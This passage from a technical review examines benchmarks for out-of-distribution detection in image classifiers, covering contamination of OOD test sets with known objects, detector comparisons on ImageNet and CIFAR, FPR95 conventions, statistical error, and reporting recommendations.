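For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used the third definition. They considered its 1,000 classes too varied to separate near-OOD from far-OOD datasets clearly by meaning, so they put the datasets on which detectors scored worst in the near-OOD group. They report that near-OOD detection on ImageNet is harder than far-OOD detection, but the grouping guarantees this, so the result is not evidence that resemblance to known classes makes detection difficult.

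The CIFAR benchmarks group OOD sets by content, so they can be used to test whether near-OOD sets are harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD sets are slightly easier for MSP, with an average AUROC of 80.27%, compared with 77.76% on the far-OOD sets.

Selecting individual images by a detector's mistakes is worse, because it also distorts comparisons between detectors. Suppose detectors A and B each accept 20% of OOD images, and their mistakes are independent. If a researcher builds a "hard" test set from the images that A accepts, A will accept all of them and B only 20%, so B will look far better even though the two are equally good.

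ImageNet-O has this problem because it includes only images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence. Another benchmark divides ImageNet-21K images into levels of difficulty using the scores of whichever detector is under test. Zhang and colleagues object that this tests different detectors on different images. Their method is safer in this respect because it sorts whole datasets, so every detector is tested on the same images.

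A score can also be low if many images in an OOD dataset actually show known objects, whether or not the OOD classes resemble the known ones. Even an excellent detector will accept those images, so the dataset will look near-OOD.

### Known objects in images labelled OOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any ID class, even in the background. They call violations of this rule ID contamination and distinguish two kinds. Categorical contamination occurs when a supposedly unseen class is the same as a known class or part of one. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". Incidental contamination occurs when a known object appears in the picture by chance, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky or a plate next to a table knife.

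They inspected 400 random images from each of eleven OOD datasets used with ImageNet to find out how common contamination is. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

The results imply a limit on the score of a perfect detector, meaning one that separates all the truly new images from ID images and treats hidden ID objects like any other ID image. If a share c of the OOD set is really ID, the detector ranks a fraction 1 − c of the OOD images correctly every time and the rest correctly half the time. At the threshold for FPR95, it accepts 95% of the hidden ID images. Therefore

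$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\frac{c}{2},\qquad \mathrm{FPR95}=0.95\,c$$

The table applies these formulas to eight of the datasets.

| OOD dataset | Images showing ID objects | AUROC of a perfect detector | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 73.3% | 50.7% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 24.3% |
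| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% | 19.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% | 2.4% |

With 400 images, the margin of error for SSB-hard is about five percentage points, so the AUROC limit lies between roughly 77% and 82%. OpenOOD uses 980 of the 1,000 SSB-hard classes, or 49,000 images. Even if the other 20 classes contained only ID images, removing them would lower the contaminated share only to about 40%.

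OpenOOD's near-OOD score for ImageNet is the average of the AUROCs on SSB-hard and NINCO. If NINCO is clean, a perfect detector would score 79.2% on SSB-hard and 100% on NINCO, for an average of about 90%. A detector that averages 80% is therefore about 10 points below the practical maximum, rather than 20.

Contamination also changes how we should read the results of Janiak and colleagues, whose best network accepted 58.3% of SSB-hard images. If the detector accepted the hidden ID images at the usual rate of 95%, they account for 39.5 percentage points of that figure. The other 18.8 points come from the 58.4% of images that are really new, so the detector accepted about 32% of those. If it instead accepted both kinds of image at the same rate, that rate would be 58.3%. The true rate for new images probably lies between 32% and 58.3%.

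### How contamination can reverse a ranking

Contamination lowers some detectors' scores more than others and can change their ranking, because detectors differ in how they treat hidden ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox (a large bat) with oranges in the background. Orange is an ImageNet class, and a ViT recognised the fruit with enough confidence for MSP to accept the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 misclassified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but it was credited with a success because its confidence was low enough for MSP to reject the image.

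The measured AUROC is a weighted average. One part is the AUROC on the truly new images, and the other is the AUROC for separating hidden ID images from ordinary ones, where an ideal detector would score 50%. Here are two invented detectors on a dataset with 41.6% contamination:

| Detector | AUROC on truly new images | AUROC on hidden ID images | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 95% | 55% | 78.4% |
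| Weaker | 90% | 75% | 83.8% |

The weaker detector scores more than five points higher because it fails to recognise known objects in the background. Its score also exceeds 79.2%, the highest score a perfect detector could get.

The effect is milder in real detectors. Using a ViT, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured FPR95 before and after removing the contaminated images from their samples. On Species, removal lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for MD. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contaminated versions had therefore understated MD's performance relative to MSP's by about seven points.

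### Cleaning by hand

A program could remove every hidden ID object only if it could already solve the problem the test set is meant to pose, so Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected all the images for NINCO themselves.

They first checked each candidate class against WordNet definitions, species lists and Wikipedia. An ImageNet class can have several keywords, and a candidate that fits any of them is not OOD. For example, the orangutan class includes the scientific name of only the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan still fits the keyword "orangutan", so it is not OOD. Northern elephant seals are acceptable because, unlike the known class "sea lion", they have no external ears.

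They then looked at every image in the chosen classes. To help them remember the 1,000 ID classes, the screen showed the five that a ViT ranked most likely. They removed an image if any part of an object from an ID class was visible, if they could not decide, or if the OOD subject was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. Because the reminders came from a single network, images with ID objects missing from its top five may have been slightly more likely to stay in the test set.

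Of the 64 classes, 35 came from Species, even though more than half of the images sampled from it contained ID objects. A badly contaminated source can therefore still supply a good test set if someone checks the images carefully.

ImageNet-OOD is a larger alternative, which Li and colleagues used to estimate the error that no score could remove. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a clean, manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes. It has about ten times as many classes as NINCO, which should make averages more precise. The 2023 audit found ID objects in 32.1% of the images sampled from ImageNet-1K-OOD, a different dataset with a similar name, but did not cover ImageNet-OOD.

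Researchers still use SSB-hard. Müller and Hein averaged over all five OpenOOD datasets for ImageNet in 2025, and Kim and Yoon tested on SSB-hard and NINCO in 2026. Reporting the two near-OOD sets separately lets readers discount the results on SSB-hard, the contaminated set. An engineer can also use the 2,715 images left after the audit, but at most 234 of them come from SSB-hard, too few to detect small differences.

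### Classes the network met in pre-training

An image outside the ID classes can still show something the network has learned to recognise. The SSB-hard classes come from ImageNet-21K, and many networks in current comparisons learned to classify ImageNet-21K before they were fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they have already trained on labelled examples of most SSB-hard classes. Eleven of the 26 fine-tuned or fully trained classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested had trained on ImageNet-21K or a large subset of it.

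Vaze and colleagues found that a ViT detected supposedly unseen classes better than its accuracy on known classes would predict, and pointed out that it had already trained on those unseen classes. The same concern applies to the CIFAR pairs, since many CIFAR-100 classes also appear in ImageNet-21K.

Measuring how much prior exposure to the OOD classes helps a pre-trained network takes two comparisons with a network trained from scratch, one on OOD classes that appeared in pre-training and one on classes that did not. The second comparison is needed because pre-training also improves features in general. If pre-training lowers the share of accepted OOD images from 60% to 30% on the first group and from 65% to 35% on the second, the gain is 30 points in both, so there is no sign that prior exposure helped. A much larger gain on the first group would suggest that it did.

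Bitterwolf and colleagues made this kind of comparison by checking every NINCO class for overlap with ImageNet-21K's 21,843 classes. They found no substantial difference in how much pre-training helped between classes that overlapped and classes that didn't. This is reassuring, but with 64 classes split into two groups, only a fairly large effect would be detectable. The two groups also differed in difficulty for several networks without pre-training, so the comparison had to include networks both with and without it.

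The fur seals show that exposure does not guarantee detection either. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and 6% as sea lions, yet MD on a ViT fine-tuned for ImageNet accepted 98% of these seals as in-distribution. Either fine-tuning had weakened the distinction between fur seals and sea lions, or MD gave it too little weight.

Whether overlap between the pre-training data and the OOD test classes makes a test unfair depends on what the engineer wants to know. If a wildlife camera will mostly photograph common animals missing from its label list, a network pre-trained on images of those animals has a real advantage, and the test should reflect it. If the system must detect a newly discovered species or a new product, the test should use classes that were absent from pre-training.

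For their bird tests, Vaze and colleagues used a network pre-trained without labels on the Places scene images, because ImageNet contains many birds that could overlap with the test set. Overlap is harder to avoid with networks such as CLIP, which learn from huge collections of web images that could include almost any common object.

### Adding known classes in unfamiliar styles

A near-OOD test that uses only ordinary photographs does not show whether a detector will reject a known object because it appears in fog or in a drawing. For applications where such images should count as ID, Zhang and colleagues add three datasets to ImageNet's ID test images and leave the OOD images unchanged.

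- ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. They sample 10,000 images evenly across the 75 combinations.
- ImageNet-R shows 200 of the ImageNet classes in other styles.
- ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of ordinary photographs of all 1,000 classes, which tests the effect of resampling.

The added images make the test much harder. On ImageNet's near-OOD sets, the AUROC of MSP with a ResNet-50 falls from 76.02% to 60.79%. The second figure conceals how badly MSP does on the added images, because it is a weighted average of the AUROCs for ordinary and added ID images. ImageNet-R has about 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, so there are 50,000 added images and 45,000 ordinary ones. The AUROC for the added images alone must then be

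$$\frac{60.79\%-\frac{45}{95}\times 76.02\%}{\frac{50}{95}}\approx 47\%$$

Slightly more than half the time, MSP therefore ranks a known object from these datasets as more likely to be out-of-distribution than an unknown one. Reporting results separately for the ordinary and added images would show this directly. It would also keep ImageNet-R from dominating the result. ImageNet-R supplies more than half of the added images but covers only a fifth of the classes.

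If only the ID images are restyled, heavy blur or an artistic style almost always indicates a known class. A detector that learned this pattern from validation data could score well without recognising new classes any better. Images of new classes should therefore be restyled too. A program generates the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so an engineer can apply the same ones to NINCO and compare blurred known objects with equally blurred unknown ones.

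## Comparing detectors on the test sets

A comparison of detectors is fair when they all score the same images with the same network, and nobody has used those images to choose settings. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenOOD v1.5's post-hoc detectors this way in 2023, so their results are a good starting point, although the networks are now old. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet that takes less computation, and a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC for each group of OOD sets. Except for the full ImageNet, the figures are also averaged over three training runs.

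| ID dataset | Near-OOD, MD | Near-OOD, RMD | Near-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, MD | Far-OOD, RMD | Far-OOD, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.20% | 89.80% | 88.03% | 89.72% | 92.20% | 90.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.69% | 80.15% | 80.27% | 69.39% | 82.92% | 77.76% |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.93% | 82.57% | 83.34% | 74.72% | 88.06% | 90.13% |
| ImageNet | 55.44% | 76.99% | 76.02% | 74.25% | 86.38% | 85.23% |

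Of MD, RMD and MSP, MD scored lowest in every comparison. On near-OOD data, RMD, which subtracts a background distance from MD, scored more than 20 points higher than MD on every benchmark except CIFAR-10, but this only brought it roughly level with MSP. The version of MD that sums over layers did very well in 2018 when tuned on the OOD data, but here it was worse than plain MD on all four benchmarks. Its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 46.31%, which is below chance.

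The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) makes no Gaussian assumption. It scales the features to length one and measures the distance to the k-th closest training image. On far-OOD data, it beat MSP on every benchmark by two to five points. On near-OOD data, it reached 90.64% on CIFAR-10, ahead of all three scores in the table, but only 71.10% on ImageNet, about five points below MSP.

Zhang and colleagues found no detector that performed best on every benchmark. ASH, which removes the smaller features and rescales the rest before the classification layer, had the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc detector on ImageNet (78.17%), but on CIFAR-10 it was almost 13 points below MSP. They also maintain a public leaderboard and an online table of results for each OOD set, which is useful because an average can hide large differences between test sets.

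### One network on five test sets

Müller and Hein give such results for SwinV2-B, an image transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet. One of the scores they tested is the energy score, which uses only the logits s_c of the classes:

$$E(z)=\log\sum_c e^{s_c(z)}$$

A low energy score suggests an OOD input. Unlike MSP, the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an MSP of 67% and an energy score of 2.4. Adding 10 to each logit raises the energy score to 12.4 but leaves MSP unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

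The table also includes NeCo, which multiplies the largest logit by the share of the feature vector's length that lies along the main directions of the training data. All the figures are FPR95, so lower is better.

| Score | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) | iNaturalist (far) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.8% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 32.5% | 21.1% | 43.4% |
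| Energy | 47.8% | 38.3% | 50.9% | 26.3% | 13.9% | 35.5% |
| NeCo | 48.7% | 32.6% | 39.8% | 17.6% | 5.8% | 28.9% |
| MD | 81.4% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 23.2% | 3.5% | 41.6% |
| RMD | 74.0% | 48.2% | 39.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 62.0% | 31.3% | 28.7% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 26.7% |

Mahalanobis++ has the best average and the best result on four of the five sets. On SSB-hard, however, it ranks sixth of the 14 scores that Müller and Hein tested, accepting 62.0% of the OOD images compared with 47.8% for the energy score.

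The five-set average doesn't show this because three of the sets are far-OOD. On those three, Mahalanobis++ averages 13.3% and the energy score 30.4%. On the two near-OOD sets, the energy score does better, with 43.1% against 46.7% for Mahalanobis++. NeCo does better than both, at 40.7%.

An average FPR95 has a practical meaning, because the threshold depends only on the ID images. It is the share of OOD inputs the system would accept if they arrived in the same mixture as the test sets. The five-set average assumes that 40% of OOD inputs are near-OOD. If a share w of them is near-OOD, split evenly between the two kinds, Mahalanobis++ and the energy score accept equally many when

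$$46.7w+13.3(1-w)=43.1w+30.4(1-w)$$

which gives w ≈ 0.83. Mahalanobis++ is therefore the better of the two unless more than about five in six OOD inputs are near-OOD.

About 41.6% of SSB-hard images contain known objects, which may also explain part of the reversal. Suppose both scores accept 38.5% of the images without known objects, while Mahalanobis++ accepts 95% of the images with them and the energy score only 61%. The totals would then match the table to within about 0.1 points, even though neither score is better at recognising new classes. Testing only on images without known objects would show whether they contribute to the reversal.

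### The same check on 43 other networks

For all 44 of their networks, Müller and Hein list the FPR95 on NINCO and the average of the two near-OOD sets, from which the SSB-hard result follows by subtraction. On SSB-hard, the energy score beat Mahalanobis++ on ten networks and tied with it, to within rounding error, on two more. Four of the ten are shown here:

| Network | SSB-hard, energy | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis++ | Near-OOD average, energy | Near-OOD average, Mahalanobis++ |
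|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 47.8% | 62.0% | 43.1% | 46.7% |
| SwinV2-L | 52.1% | 59.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 49.2% | 54.6% | 46.1% | 41.7% |
| ViT-H, pre-trained with CLIP | 42.5% | 47.9% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

In seven of the ten cases, including the last three here, the near-OOD average still favours Mahalanobis++ because its lead on NINCO is larger than its loss on SSB-hard. The average over all five sets favours it on all 44 networks, so that average alone doesn't show that the ranking on SSB-hard is sometimes different.

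Nine of the ten networks had trained on ImageNet-21K labels or a large subset of them, so earlier exposure to the SSB-hard classes could have helped the energy score. But the energy score generally did worse on both NINCO and SSB-hard for networks without this pre-training, so exposure to the test classes need not explain its results.

Far-OOD averages can also hide differences between scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared scores on a fine-tuned ViT with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. When it divided the OOD sets into near and far, eight scores tied for the lead on the far sets. When it divided them into near, middle and far, one score led on the middle sets and two others led on the far sets.

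### Which errors FPR95 counts

Müller and Hein's FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted as ID. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. The 54.80% quoted earlier from *RankOOD* for MSP probably follows Zhang and colleagues' convention, since the AUROC reported with it matches the near-OOD figure they give for CIFAR-100 in OpenOOD v1.5.

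The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two detectors both give ID images Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but score OOD images differently.

| Detector | OOD scores, mean (standard deviation) | AUROC | OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images pass | ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (1) | 92.1% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
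| B | 3 (2) | 91.0% | 24.9% | 61.4% |

B gives most OOD images very high scores, but a long tail of them score as low as ID images. These low scores matter little when the threshold is set from the ID scores, but catching 95% of the OOD images requires a threshold below the average ID score.

Contaminated test sets widen the gap between the conventions. On SSB-hard, a perfect detector has an FPR95 of 39.5% when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. To catch 95% of the OOD set instead, it would have to reject most of the hidden ID images as well. If c is the contaminated share, the fraction of ID images it must reject is

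$$\frac{0.95-(1-c)}{c}=1-\frac{0.05}{c}$$

With c = 0.416, this is 88%.

AUROC is the same whichever group is treated as positive, provided that higher scores indicate that group. However, AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, MD has a higher AUROC than the energy score, 89.4% against 86.0%, so it ranks more pairs of ID and OOD images correctly. But at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, which an operator might use, MD accepts 58.2% of the OOD images and the energy score accepts 38.3%.

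FPR95 also separates detectors less sharply in statistical tests. In the *Systematic Analysis*, an average of 4.1 scores tied for the lead under FPR95, compared with 2.5 under AUGRC, the paper's main measure. The top-ranked score under AUGRC was still among the leaders under FPR95 in 83% of the settings.

A comparison can either include or exclude ID images that the classifier labels wrongly. MSP tends to give these images low confidence, so including them penalises MSP even though low confidence in a wrong label is appropriate. The *Systematic Analysis* compares OOD images only with correctly classified ID images. In OpenOOD, the CIFAR-100 classifier misclassifies 22.75% of the ID images, and MSP has a near-OOD AUROC of 80.27%. If MSP could not distinguish the misclassified images from OOD images at all, its AUROC on the correctly classified images would be about 89%.

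### Settings chosen on the test data

Zhang and colleagues name four earlier papers that used test images to choose settings, including the ones that introduced ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector. OpenOOD v1.5 instead keeps the setting with the highest AUROC on its validation images. Under this procedure, ODIN's near-OOD AUROC was 0.4 to 5.2 points below MSP's on all four benchmarks. OpenGAN, from another of the four papers, had a near-OOD AUROC of 53.71% on CIFAR-10, close to chance. The networks and OOD sets also differed from those in the earlier papers, so the change in tuning may not explain all of the decline from their results.

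Tuning on the test set inflates results even when the setting makes no real difference. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings, and each measured AUROC has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If these errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. In practice the errors are usually correlated because every setting is tested on the same images, which makes the effect smaller. A greater danger is that the chosen setting suits the OOD classes in the test set and fails on others.

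MD, RMD, Mahalanobis++ and MSP have no settings that need OOD images, so comparing them with a detector tuned on such images can favour the tuned detector. Using separate validation images avoids tuning directly on the test set, but tuning still relies on the engineer knowing something about future OOD inputs. The *Systematic Analysis* chose its settings on ID images alone, which is closer to what an engineer with no OOD examples could do.

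### One network or many

A ranking of detectors on one network may not hold for another, even one with the same architecture. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that classifies 76.2% of ImageNet test images correctly. Müller and Hein used one that reached 80.9%, trained on the same dataset with a newer recipe. The table compares average AUROCs from the two studies over the same five OOD datasets. The 2023 averages were calculated from the near-OOD and far-OOD results.

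| Score | ResNet-50, 76.2% accuracy | ResNet-50, 80.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 88.7% | 60.8% |
| Energy | 84.0% | 52.6% |
| RMD | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| KNN | 82.5% | 79.7% |
| MSP | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| MD | 66.7% | 86.5% |

MD moves from last place to first, while the energy score falls almost to chance. Small differences in the code or image lists may contribute but are unlikely to explain changes of 20 or 30 points. A researcher who tested only one of these networks could conclude that MD is the best or the worst of these detectors, depending on the network.

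Within a single study, training can also matter more than the choice of score. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image, ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose from 78.17% to 82.16%, a gain almost twice ASH's original lead over MSP. A comparison that changes both the score and the network therefore cannot show which change helped.

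Testing many networks reduces this problem. The *Systematic Analysis* cites a comparison of 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet, in which no detector was best for every training recipe. Such a comparison should state how often each score is best and how far it trails the best score otherwise. Networks from the same family tend to behave alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

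### Training runs and test images

Networks trained the same way still differ, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the images. In OpenOOD's three runs on CIFAR-10, MD's near-OOD AUROC averaged 84.20% with a standard deviation of 2.40 points. The standard error of the average is 2.40/√3, or about 1.4 points. With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, from about 78% to 90%. MSP's average, 88.03%, lies inside this interval.

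Those two averages alone are therefore weak evidence that MSP is better on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, MSP is clearly better, since it led by more than 21 points and MD's standard deviation was only 0.09. Both scores used the same three networks, so the most informative comparison is the difference between them in each run. A network with unusually good features may help both scores, and taking the difference removes some of that shared variation.

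Even with one fixed network, AUROC depends on which test images the researcher happened to use. A standard approximation for the standard error, due to Hanley and McNeil, is

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{Q_1-A^2}{n_{\mathrm{ID}}}+\frac{Q_2-A^2}{n_{\mathrm{OOD}}}},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here A is the AUROC and the n's are the numbers of images. Q₁ is the probability that two random OOD images both score higher than one random ID image, and Q₂ is the probability that one OOD image scores higher than two ID images. With A = 0.81, Q₁ − A² is 0.025 and Q₂ − A² is 0.069, which gives the following errors:

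| Images on each side | Standard error of an 81% AUROC | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 points | ±6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | ±0.6 points |

These expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume exponentially distributed scores, but Gaussian scores give almost the same result.

The standard error of the difference between two detectors' AUROCs depends on how correlated the two estimates are. With 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 out-of-distribution images, it is 0.43 points if the estimates are independent and 0.2 if their correlation is 0.8, which can happen when both detectors score the same images. On CIFAR-100, RMD scores 0.12 points below MSP, and this difference is too small to rank them in either case.

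The formula doesn't account for the grouping of images into classes. A researcher can correct for this on a set like NINCO by drawing 64 classes at random from its 64, allowing repeats, and recalculating the difference between the detectors. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference depends on the choice of classes.

### From FPR95 to correct alarms

The best NINCO result in Müller and Hein's comparison is an FPR95 of 18.4%, for Mahalanobis++ with ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network. At the corresponding threshold, the detector catches 81.6% of the OOD images and raises a false alarm on 5% of the ID images. If it ran on 10,000 inputs, of which 1 in 100 was OOD and resembled the NINCO images, it would catch about 82 of the 100 OOD inputs but also flag 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only about 14% of its 577 alarms would be correct.

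In general, if π is the share of inputs that are OOD and F is the FPR95, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F)+0.05(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Correct alarms, FPR95 of 18.4% | Correct alarms, FPR95 of 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 95% |

When 1 input in 100 is OOD, even a detector that caught every OOD input at this threshold would be right in only 17% of its alarms, so the low figure comes mostly from rejecting 5% of ID inputs. A threshold that accepts more ID inputs reduces false alarms but misses more OOD inputs. If both groups had Gaussian scores with equal spread, accepting 99% of ID inputs would raise the share of correct alarms from 14% to 37% but lower the share of OOD inputs caught from 82% to 59%. Real score distributions have other shapes, so operators should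 measure both rates at the threshold they plan to use.

Zhang and colleagues also report AUPR, the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of OOD images detected. AUPR depends on the share of OOD images in the test set rather than in the application. With OpenOOD's 45,000 ID test images, random guessing gives an AUPR of about 12% on NINCO and 52% on SSB-hard, because SSB-hard has many more images. AUPR values from the two sets are therefore not directly comparable.

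### What to report

A reader can check and reuse a comparison if it includes the following:

1. The lists of ID and OOD test files, with any known contamination and any OOD classes that the network met in pre-training.
2. The exact network weights, the training data and recipe, the ID accuracy, and the layer that supplies the features.
3. Every setting of every detector, how many values the researcher tried, and which images decided between them.
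4. Results for MSP, the energy score, MD, RMD and Mahalanobis++ on the same network as the new detector.
5. AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD set before any average, and for each class where the set has few of them.
6. FPR95 defined in words, such as "the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images pass", and a statement of whether the ID images include misclassified ones.
7. The difference between detectors in each training run, with an interval from resampling the OOD classes.
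8. For a planned application, the expected share of OOD inputs, the threshold, the number of false alarms per 1,000 inputs, and the share of OOD inputs missed.
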